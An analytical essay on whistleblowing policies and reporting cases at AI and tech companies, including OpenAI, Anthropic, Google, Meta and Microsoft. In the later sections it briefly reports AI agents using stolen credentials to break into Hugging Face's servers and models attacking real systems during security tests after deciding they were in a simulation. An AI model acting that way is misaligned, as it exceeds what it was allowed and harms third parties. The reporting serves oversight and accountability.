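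Anthropic says on its transparency page that it uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If the skipped test appeared only in the compliance framework, the engineer would be reporting a possible violation of state law but not a breach of the policy that the published channel covers. The same page describes three main routes for safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses, a forum for suggesting improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Her concern about the weak test would fit the forum best. Anthropic does not say there whether staff can use the forum anonymously or whether anyone has to answer them.

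Besides running a channel, Anthropic gives staff information that could prompt a report. It shares lightly redacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and says that employees who see the full version can object if the public one omits too much. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the full version. Anthropic now guarantees only that at least 200 people will receive it, citing the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. This may well be necessary for security, but fewer people can now notice an omission.

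### What the other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI and grades companies on safety, compared eight developers in late 2025. OpenAI was the only one with a public whistleblowing policy at the time, and Anthropic released its own later.

Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy and had given no reason. Google's code of conduct lists several places to raise concerns and bans retaliation against employees and contractors. In a survey, Google gave the institute more detail, including how it investigates concerns and how long it takes, so it evidently has rules on these points. Meta's code refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public cannot retrieve, although the code describes reporting channels and the company links to an integrity line. xAI stated that its employees can raise concerns with government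 agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". This wording covers a model that is about to help someone attack a power station more clearly than it covers a weak test.

Alibaba's code of ethics directs staff to a compliance officer and bans retaliation. The institute found no public policy at the other two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Microsoft, which was not among the eight companies, has a public, company-wide code of conduct with several reporting routes, as do Google and Meta.

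A company-wide code of conduct is mainly useful for reporting misconduct. An engineer can use it to find out where to report a colleague who took a bribe, and she can report a skipped test to the same address. She is much less likely to learn from it who would assess a claim that a test is too weak, or what they would be trying to decide. OpenAI's published answer may be unsatisfactory, but employees can read it before deciding where to report a concern.

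AIWI has pressed for more disclosure through its Publish Your Policies campaign, which it began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, among them former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. By AIWI's count in December 2025, four of six major AI companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral) had still not published their policies or had published only fragments.

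### How outsiders rated the policies

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy before the new one appeared. It compared the text with Transparency International's principles for internal reporting systems and with the EU directive, and cross-checked it against the Future of Life Institute's data. Specialists including Vandekerckhove and an employment lawyer reviewed the analysis. AIWI made 13 recommendations and considered five of them critical. It later found that the new policy at least partly met eight of the 13, including three of the critical five.

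The figure of 8 out of 13 measures how far OpenAI moved towards one organisation's list of recommendations, not the overall quality of its policy, and a partly met recommendation counts the same as a fully met one. A company that started with a better policy would have received fewer recommendations and had less room to improve. AIWI also calls its assessment preliminary. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the feedback, so the figure does not show that outside pressure works.

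OpenAI's new timetable for acknowledgements and updates, which AIWI praises, is part of its procedure for misconduct. AIWI treats safety concerns as a category with its own review, and for these OpenAI says only that Compliance will follow up and report when the review is over. The timetable is therefore a smaller improvement than it appears, because the people AIWI most wants to help have gained a dedicated route but no deadline.

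Its remaining criticisms are more persuasive. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the legal department and senior executives, and it does not rule out using legal privilege to withhold investigation records if the reporter later sues. Withholding records bears on whether the channel exists to learn from reports or to contain them, because a company that wanted only to understand a fault would have little reason to keep the findings from the person who discovered it.

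The Future of Life Institute instead read public documents and surveyed the companies, then judged separately whether each had published a policy and how good it was. The survey allowed the institute to consider rules that outsiders cannot see, such as Google's. But companies describe themselves favourably in surveys, and the institute had no accounts from people who had reported concerns to compare with the answers. A company that skipped the questions, as Z.ai did, could look worse than one that gave flattering answers.

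### What a policy can prove

A published policy proves what a company promised and when. An engineer can quote OpenAI's 30-day deadline to an investigator who has ignored her for six weeks, and a journalist can compare one version with the next. But AIWI points out that internal policies in the United States do not usually create legal rights without explicit wording to that effect, and that most technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will. If OpenAI broke its promise not to retaliate, an employee would probably need a statute such as SB 53 or section 1102.5 to win in court.

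A policy's text is better evidence of a channel's limits than of its performance. When OpenAI states that it does not formally investigate safety concerns, there is little reason to doubt it, because a company gains nothing by understating what it offers. Its promise to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days is weaker evidence, because a company can easily make such a promise and not keep it. Some hotlines in Soltes's test were unreachable, and reading a policy that advertised one would not have revealed the problem.

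Missing information is harder to interpret. OpenAI may allow appeals that its policy does not mention, and Google may have an excellent procedure that it keeps private. AIWI argues that companies which have not published their policies are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's 2024 one. This doesn't follow, because by AIWI's own account OpenAI published its policy after a scandal, so publication may depend more on public pressure than on quality. Google and Meta have also been listed companies for many years and have therefore had to maintain complaint procedures for accounting matters, though this does not guarantee that they handle safety concerns well.

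AIWI calls publishing a policy the first level of transparency, and publishing how people use the channel and what comes of it the second. The second level would cover the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, cases of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. In its December 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to monitoring compliance through internal and external reviews, which AIWI describes as a first among frontier developers, but it had not committed to publishing the results regularly.

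Outsiders could verify some promises with little effort. Anthropic's framework provides for an independent review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. A reviewer with access to the board's papers could check in an afternoon whether the board had received its quarterly updates on reports. Establishing whether a report had changed how the company tests its models would take far longer, and Anthropic has limited the review to procedure rather than outcomes.

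## Cases at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Lawsuits, leaks and open letters sometimes reveal how a company handled an awkward report. Six people who worked at Microsoft, Google or Meta (Facebook until October 2021) became known for raising concerns about their employer's products or research. Their employers dispute much of what they say.

### An image generator at Microsoft

Through his own research, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He told his managers about it on 1 December 2023. Microsoft had built its own tool, Copilot Designer, on the same model.

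Jones's managers told him to report it through Microsoft's internal system for security incidents as well. The team handling the report replied the same day that it monitored Microsoft's network and accounts for cyber threats, that his report did not seem to affect either, and that he could send feedback through OpenAI's website. It closed the case in the same message, the text of which Jones later gave to GeekWire.

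Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. Five days later he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and told his managers about it. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post immediately, and that an explanation would follow by email. Jones deleted the post but says he never received the explanation.

In late January 2024, after explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. Microsoft then told GeekWire that it had investigated his report and found that his technique did not bypass the filters in any of its image tools. It also said that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI, and that it had recommended he use its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public. OpenAI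 said that it had investigated immediately and that the technique did not work.

The companies may be right about the technique, but their answer does not address Jones's second complaint. His letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), described harmful images that appeared without any attempt to get around the filters. For example, the prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of the model could occasionally produce suggestive images from innocent prompts. Jones's complaint was therefore a safety concern about a known weakness, and a security team looking for intruders had no obvious reason to take it on.

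Referring Jones to OpenAI may also have sent his report to the wrong company. He told the Associated Press that the core problem lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If so, Microsoft could have reduced the harm by improving its own filters, even if OpenAI changed nothing.

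Jones also reported several problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, whose email address reached five employees. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it. This is only Jones's account, but it describes the same fault as the aviation cases, where an office received accurate reports but did not pass them to anyone who had to act. In February he described the problem on an internal forum, where his post drew more than 70,000 views, so Microsoft almost certainly knew about it by then.

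Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool. When it refused, he suggested warning users and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". On 6 March he wrote to the board committee and the Federal Trade Commission, and the press reported both letters the same day. Soon afterwards Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts he had complained about, including "pro-choice", GZERO Media reported. According to The Decoder (2024), the tool also stopped drawing teenagers with assault rifles but still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

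A Microsoft spokesperson said the company adjusts its filters continuously, but Jones had been complaining for three months, and the timing suggests that outside attention made a difference. We can't tell whether the press or the board mattered more, because both learned of his complaint on the same day. Blocking particular prompts was also single-loop learning. Jones had asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports about AI, and AIWI's *Shane Jones* found no public information on whether the board acted on any of his requests.

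Jones kept his job. OpenAI met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw.

### A chip-design result at Google

Unlike Jones, who was a volunteer, Satrajit Chatterjee was assigned to judge whether a Google research project had commercial potential, as part of his job as a senior engineering manager. The project used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to decide where to place the large components of a computer chip. In April 2020 its researchers posted a paper claiming that the method produced "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours.

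Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), a sworn court document, gives his side. In 2020 his team tested the new method and found that commercial software was competitive with it. They also found that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that improves a layout through many small changes, reliably beat it. Google was then negotiating a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a company that sold chip-design software. Chatterjee told his managers that Google could face a fraud charge if it kept presenting the method to partners as superior.

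In November 2020 he sent six senior colleagues a memorandum. He did not ask for an investigation into scientific misconduct, because he expected one to be slow and likely to leak. The recipients argued by email for much of the month, and some of them defended him. The discussion ended with a suggestion that the two teams run a joint study. In March 2021 the study found that the two methods did about equally well on most parts of a chip, but annealing was faster and did better on crowded parts. A member of the original project reproduced the result.

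Until then Google had handled the disagreement fairly well, since senior people had heard the objection and somebody had tested it. But Google's human resources staff had also received a complaint about Chatterjee's conduct. In April 2021 Google gave him a written warning for raising concerns in an unprofessional way, including "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year. In June *Nature* published the project's paper.

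Chatterjee then emailed Google's chief executive and, with colleagues, wrote a paper criticising the result. Google set up a committee to decide whether they could publish it. The chair reported up to Jeff Dean, the head of research, who was an author of the *Nature* paper. When Chatterjee raised possible misconduct, the chair replied that the committee would not look into it and referred him to human resources, which had twice investigated his behaviour but, he says, never asked about the substance of his fraud concerns. If his account is right, neither group examined his allegation.

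Chatterjee says he also avoided the word "fraud" at a committee meeting in February 2022 because Google had given him a warning for using it. Argyris described this kind of softening. It could have lost Chatterjee his protection under California's section 1102.5, because vague wording makes it easier for an employer to treat a concern as a scientific disagreement rather than a report of lawbreaking.

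In March 2022 the committee refused to let Chatterjee's team publish. He said he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board, and Google fired him that month.

Google's researchers give a very different account. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write that an independent committee found the critical paper's experiments did not support its conclusions. They add that another Google team had reproduced their results. They also quote a Google investigator's account that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence. Chatterjee denies saying this.

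In court, Google called the affair "a disagreement between scientists". In July 2023 a California judge tentatively ruled that the case could continue, because a dispute can be an internal personnel matter and still involve a disclosure of unlawful conduct (Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023)). The judge considered only whether Chatterjee's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. AIWI says Google later settled, so no trial established why it fired him.

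Researchers also still disagree about whether he was right about the science. *Nature* reviewed the paper again and in 2024 let it stand with an addendum. Google used the method for 10 layouts in one generation of its AI chips and for 25 two generations later. But in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) concludes from two sets of experiments that the method does worse than simulated annealing and commercial software. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov helped write the rejected paper and works for a company that sells competing tools.

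They also object that outside researchers tested the method without first training it on other chips, when its main advantage is that it can learn from them. A revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) partly answers this objection by starting from a trained model that Google had released. On one large modern design, simulated annealing still did better with a fraction of the computing power. The method could be useful to Google even if Google's paper exaggerated its advantage over older ones, and such exaggeration would not prove fraud.

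The people Chatterjee accused also had a legitimate interest. Markov notes that the two lead researchers complained of persistent fraud allegations. Google therefore had to handle complaints about both their research and a colleague's conduct. It settled the conduct complaint within months because human resources staff knew how to handle it, but the research complaint needed specialists who did not report to one of the authors.

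### Timnit Gebru and the review of research papers

Google's review of research papers had already led to a public dispute in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training data. Google was building such models. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

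Gebru asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company did not meet her conditions. She also criticised Google's treatment of women and minorities in an email to an internal group. Google ended her employment in December. It said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

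Gebru's case is relevant to internal reporting because a company that reviews its researchers' papers before publication will learn about some risks through those reviews, and the reviewers may see the findings mainly as a threat to its reputation. She had not reported to a hotline or accused Google of breaking a law. After weeks of public protest, Google told staff in February 2021 that it would change how it reviewed papers and handled some departures. The paper appeared the following month with its argument about language models intact.

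### Harms that Facebook had already measured

At Facebook, some of the best-known evidence of harm came from the company's own research. Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on countering misinformation and later espionage, says she complained internally that her team was understaffed. Before leaving in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*.

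One of the studies found that 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook responded that the press had misrepresented the research. It said that on most other problems, such as loneliness, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. About two weeks after the newspaper described the study, Facebook paused work on an Instagram for children under 13. A reporting channel would have added little, because the company had already commissioned the research and read the results.

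In October 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned as a consultant, emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about a survey of Instagram users. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar met the head of Instagram, but he later told a Senate committee that Zuckerberg never replied. He went public in 2023.

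Meta answered, correctly, that surveys of what users perceive and counts of content that breaks its rules measure different things. But the two can give executives very different ideas of the same problem. If one in 2,000 posts is abusive and a teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, the chance that she sees at least one abusive post in a week is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^1,400, or about 50 percent. An executive who looked only at the share of abusive posts would think the problem was rare. Meta also said that surveys like Béjar's had led it to introduce features such as warnings before people post hurtful comments. If so, some of this research changed the product without outside pressure, though not in the way Béjar had asked.

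In a more recent case, Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, alleging that it had retaliated against him for raising security concerns. He also alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could copy it without detection. He says he warned his managers repeatedly from 2021, wrote to Zuckerberg and reported the matter to the SEC before Meta dismissed him in February 2025. Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted, and noted that the Labor Department had rejected his retaliation complaint. The public cannot see how Meta handled his warnings or easily check whether his performance had declined.

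Employees can also face pressure after they leave. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. Transformer reports that at a public event in London, she closed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker to answer whenever Facebook came up.

### Comparing the six cases

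| | Whom they told inside | What happened to them | What changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, Microsoft | Managers, a security team, the responsible-AI office, an internal forum | Kept his job | Microsoft blocked some prompts after his letters became public |
| Chatterjee, Google | Managers, the chief executive, a committee, human resources | Warning, then dismissal | His team halted a commercial project before any publicity; the published paper stood |
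| Gebru, Google | Managers, through the review of her paper | Google says she resigned; she says it fired her | Google announced changes to paper reviews after public protest |
| Haugen, Facebook | Managers, about staffing | Left before going public | Facebook paused a planned product after press reports |
| Béjar, Facebook | The chief executive and other executives | His contract ended | Meta says that surveys like his led to new features |
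| Baig, Meta | Managers and the chief executive | Dismissed; Meta cites his performance | Disputed |

These employees had people they could tell. Jones tried at least four routes at Microsoft, and Chatterjee and Baig both wrote to their chief executives. A new hotline would have given them one more recipient but would not have settled who had to decide on their complaints. Microsoft's security team, its responsible-AI office and OpenAI could each regard Jones's complaint as another's responsibility.

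The corrections the companies made after publicity were also fairly small. Microsoft blocked prompts but kept selling the tool, and Facebook paused a product that it had not yet launched. Widder and colleagues similarly found that software engineers' employers fixed bugs more readily than they reconsidered products. The timing at Microsoft, Google and Facebook fits Argyris's theory of threatening errors, though we know about these cases only because they became public.

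Chatterjee and Baig both lost their jobs after alleging that their employers were breaking the law, while Jones, who mainly alleged that a product was unsafe, kept his. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern. But American employees usually need to allege lawbreaking to gain legal protection, and that kind of allegation may also make employers most defensive.

### Corrections that nobody hears about

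The clearest example in these cases of a problem being corrected without publicity came midway through Chatterjee's dispute. In the November 2020 emails, he wrote that his team had decided to halt its commercial work on the method with the chip-software company because the claims made for it would have been highly misleading. That decision stopped a possible deception before any outsider knew about it. The correction was easier than most because the team that found the problem could stop the work itself. We know about it only because Google later fired Chatterjee and he sued.

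Microsoft's review of sensitive uses of AI should produce other examples. Employees must submit a planned use for review if it could cause serious harm, threaten human rights, or affect someone's access to things like credit or a job. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police agency for use in officers' cars and body cameras, because errors would have led officers to stop innocent women and members of minorities too often. The review is meant for decisions like this, but the example comes from a senior executive and concerns a proposed sale, rather than an employee's warning about something the company was already doing.

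Interviews can uncover a few more cases in which a company fixed the problem, such as the crane-software error in Widder and colleagues' study. Most will stay hidden, because an engineer whose company fixed the problem has no reason to call a journalist, and publishing the story might reveal who made the report. The company may also not want customers or their lawyers to know about the fault. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article says that almost all the whistleblowers who approached him had first tried an official channel without success, but he would not expect to hear from people whose channels worked.

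A list of known cases therefore cannot give a success rate. In a hypothetical example, two companies each receive 10,000 reports. One fixes 90 percent of the problems and the other fixes 30 percent. At both companies, one in 1,000 fixed problems becomes public, compared with one in 20 unfixed problems.

| | Fixes 90% | Fixes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed problems that become public | 9 | 3 |
| Unfixed problems that become public | 50 | 350 |
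| Unfixed problems as a share of public cases | 85% | 99% |

Both companies would look terrible in news coverage. Six public cases drawn at random would all be failures about 37 percent of the time at the better company and 95 percent of the time at the worse one, so six failures would be only weak evidence of which company they came from.

The number of public cases (59 against 353) would be more informative, but only alongside the number of reports each company received, which the major AI companies do not publish. Other companies often do. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which found that 54 percent published statistics on their whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

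## Cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic also do not publish how many reports their channels receive, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from disputes that became public. Anthropic has described several of its own safety failures, which gives some idea of how it finds and corrects mistakes.

### A promise of silence tied to equity

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle more powerful AI responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused or later broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

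The agreement also barred signers from saying that it existed, so few outsiders knew about it until the news site Vox described it in mid-May. Within a week OpenAI was releasing former employees from the promise, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024) to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI later told senators that it had voided the terms for all current and former staff.

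Altman wrote that he had not known about the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without noticing the terms, so the signature doesn't prove he knew about them. But a threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out, because former employees can't test it without risking their equity.

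The correction was fast, but it began only after a journalist had found out, as Argyris's theory of threatening errors would predict. It also left some financial pressure on staff. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. An engineer whose equity vests over several years still has a lot to lose by annoying her employer.

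In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop anyone from talking to regulators.

### A security memo to the board

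OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team studying how to control AI systems more capable than people, the same month Kokotajlo left. Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June. In 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He says the board then pressed management about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

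OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for a leak. He had sent a planning document about safety to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. He also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the memo. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure.

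Both sides agree that he took his concerns to the board and that OpenAI later dismissed him. They disagree about whether the two were connected, and only the company's records could show how much the memo influenced the dismissal. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the warning may have done damage, because employees who do not trust their managers need to be able to reach the board, and anyone who heard about the warning would have hesitated to try.

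### Four requests in an open letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to make four promises, and OpenAI has clearly met only the first.

| What the signatories wanted companies to promise | OpenAI's position by 2026 |
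|---|---|
| Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | It withdrew the terms in May 2024 |
| To offer an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | It has an anonymous line, but its own Compliance team receives the reports |
| To let staff raise risks with the public and with independent experts, provided they protect trade secrets | It allows reports to public authorities, but treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders as misconduct |
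| Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | It makes no such promise, and treats leaks to the media as misconduct |

OpenAI told senators that it had opened its anonymous line in March 2024, before the open letter and Vox's article. It first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements. According to The Information, AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against legislation that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that it could lead to the disclosure of trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

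In August 2024, Senator Warren's office asked OpenAI how many reports its whistleblowing line had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether the company had penalised anyone who had made one. The answers would have covered several measures of whether a channel works. OpenAI has not regularly published such figures.

The same letter describes a real case much like the engineer's skipped test. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and the press asked questions. The senator's office asked whether OpenAI had since changed its process for reviewing products before release, and requested a list of every case in which a product had bypassed that process. If OpenAI had learned from the incident, it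 should be able to answer the first question easily.

### Failures that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on staff reports about breaches of its safety framework, but the public gets no equivalent. The contents list of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has an entry for how outside users can report problems but none for reports from staff.

Anthropic has nevertheless disclosed several lapses, and in some cases we know how it found out.

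| Problem | How Anthropic learned of it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late tests and unclear records in the first year of its safety framework | Unclear | Tracked compliance more clearly and made the framework more flexible |
| Contractors used models without biological-weapon filters for 11 months | Unclear | Searched past conversations and raised its earlier risk rating |
| Contractors used models outside their assigned work | A tip from outside | Contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route that day |
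| Models attacked real systems during security tests | A review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure | Widened its monitoring and asked outside testers to adopt new practices |

None of the public accounts links a correction to an employee's report. They show that Anthropic corrects some faults and discloses them publicly, which is more than most companies do, but they are not evidence that its channel works. Staff could have reported the problems in the first two rows anonymously or mentioned them in a meeting, or the problems could have been found without staff involvement.

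Anthropic's early lapses under the framework were minor. Some evaluations were three days late, for example, according to AI Productivity, and Anthropic said the risk was minimal. Anthropic used the lapses to justify making the rules more flexible and tracking compliance more clearly. Changing the rules in response to a breach is double-loop learning by Argyris and Schön's definition, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the old rules were too rigid or merely inconvenient.

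A far more serious case involved the filters that are supposed to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), based on the company's August risk report, explains that the filters did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs of suspicious conversations, so the people who reviewed those logs had no record of these conversations.

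In February, midway through this period, Anthropic published a risk report that listed manual vetting of users exempt from the filters as a safeguard. However, outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. In its August report, Anthropic admitted that the February report had not considered these platforms, and raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

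All Anthropic staff with regular clearance could read the February report with few or no redactions, and the gap stayed open until April. Perhaps nobody who read it knew about the contractors, or perhaps somebody did and told the company, which is how it found the gap. If Anthropic said which of these happened, outsiders would have their first real evidence about whether sharing risk reports with staff prompts them to speak up.

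Anthropic investigated the damage by having a model search the contractors' conversations, The Next Web reports. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and roughly 378 from people paid to attack the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the paid attackers' conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that a malicious person could probably have been hired to do that work. If 11 of the roughly 378 conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 40 percent of the time. The company may well be right that the gap did little harm, but the sample is too small to rule out a few bad cases.

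Anthropic seems to have learned about the attacks during its security tests because OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It began going through its test records on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, whereas TWA's pilots received no such warning from United. Representative Casar's office wrote that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. In one case, a model recognised that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

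According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company then extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of AI agents, began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These measures go well beyond repairing the tests that failed. It will take longer to establish whether they prevent a recurrence, and there is at least one discouraging sign. The August report included criticism that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. We can't tell whether the later failures happened after anyone had noticed the first.

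That criticism came from one of Anthropic's own models. The company gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified, and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. It also disclosed that senior staff had argued for and against raising the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them. The estimate did go up. The argument among senior staff is some of the best public evidence that people at Anthropic disagree openly about risk, but it is little evidence of whether a junior engineer could have started that argument.

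Human outsiders have also found fault with the reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. METR had seen some non-public material, so its objection resembles one an employee might make about a weak test. The August report used a new measure of whether models could diagnose research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, though there is no public evidence that METR's criticism led to it.

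In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to admit to all of them. That is a reasonable view of the company's candour. But he also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. Anthropic chose which failures to describe, and outsiders cannot compare them with the reports the board received.

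### A resignation that reached Congress

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In a resignation letter published on X, he warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the letter had more than 100 million views within days and helped to bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. The speaker of New York's city council had urged AI whistleblowers to testify about a package of AI bills, and Coxon was due to appear at a hearing on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

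Coxon both resigned and complained, which Hirschman treated as alternatives, and so gave managers his reasons for leaving. So did Jan Leike, an OpenAI executive who left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But they were criticising a company's priorities, or the whole race to build AI, and an investigator cannot confirm or correct such a problem as she could a missing test. Coxon's letter shows how much attention one insider can attract, but it therefore does not show that Anthropic's channel had failed him.

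### Two disputes over dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who describe the case, point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation.

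The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because objecting to risky launches is part of a safety executive's job. If she objects to something every month, she will have raised an objection in the few weeks before any dismissal, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's treatment of similar complaints against executives who had not opposed a launch would be more informative.

The better-documented dispute began with a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a large group of its AI agents had used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

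ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what each of them had done.

Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and says the company gave him no more detail. Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

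*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026), gives more of the three researchers' account. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported this within minutes. Koch and the co-authors support AI whistleblowers and openly side with the three, so the article is a good source for the researchers' claims but a poor one for judging who is right.

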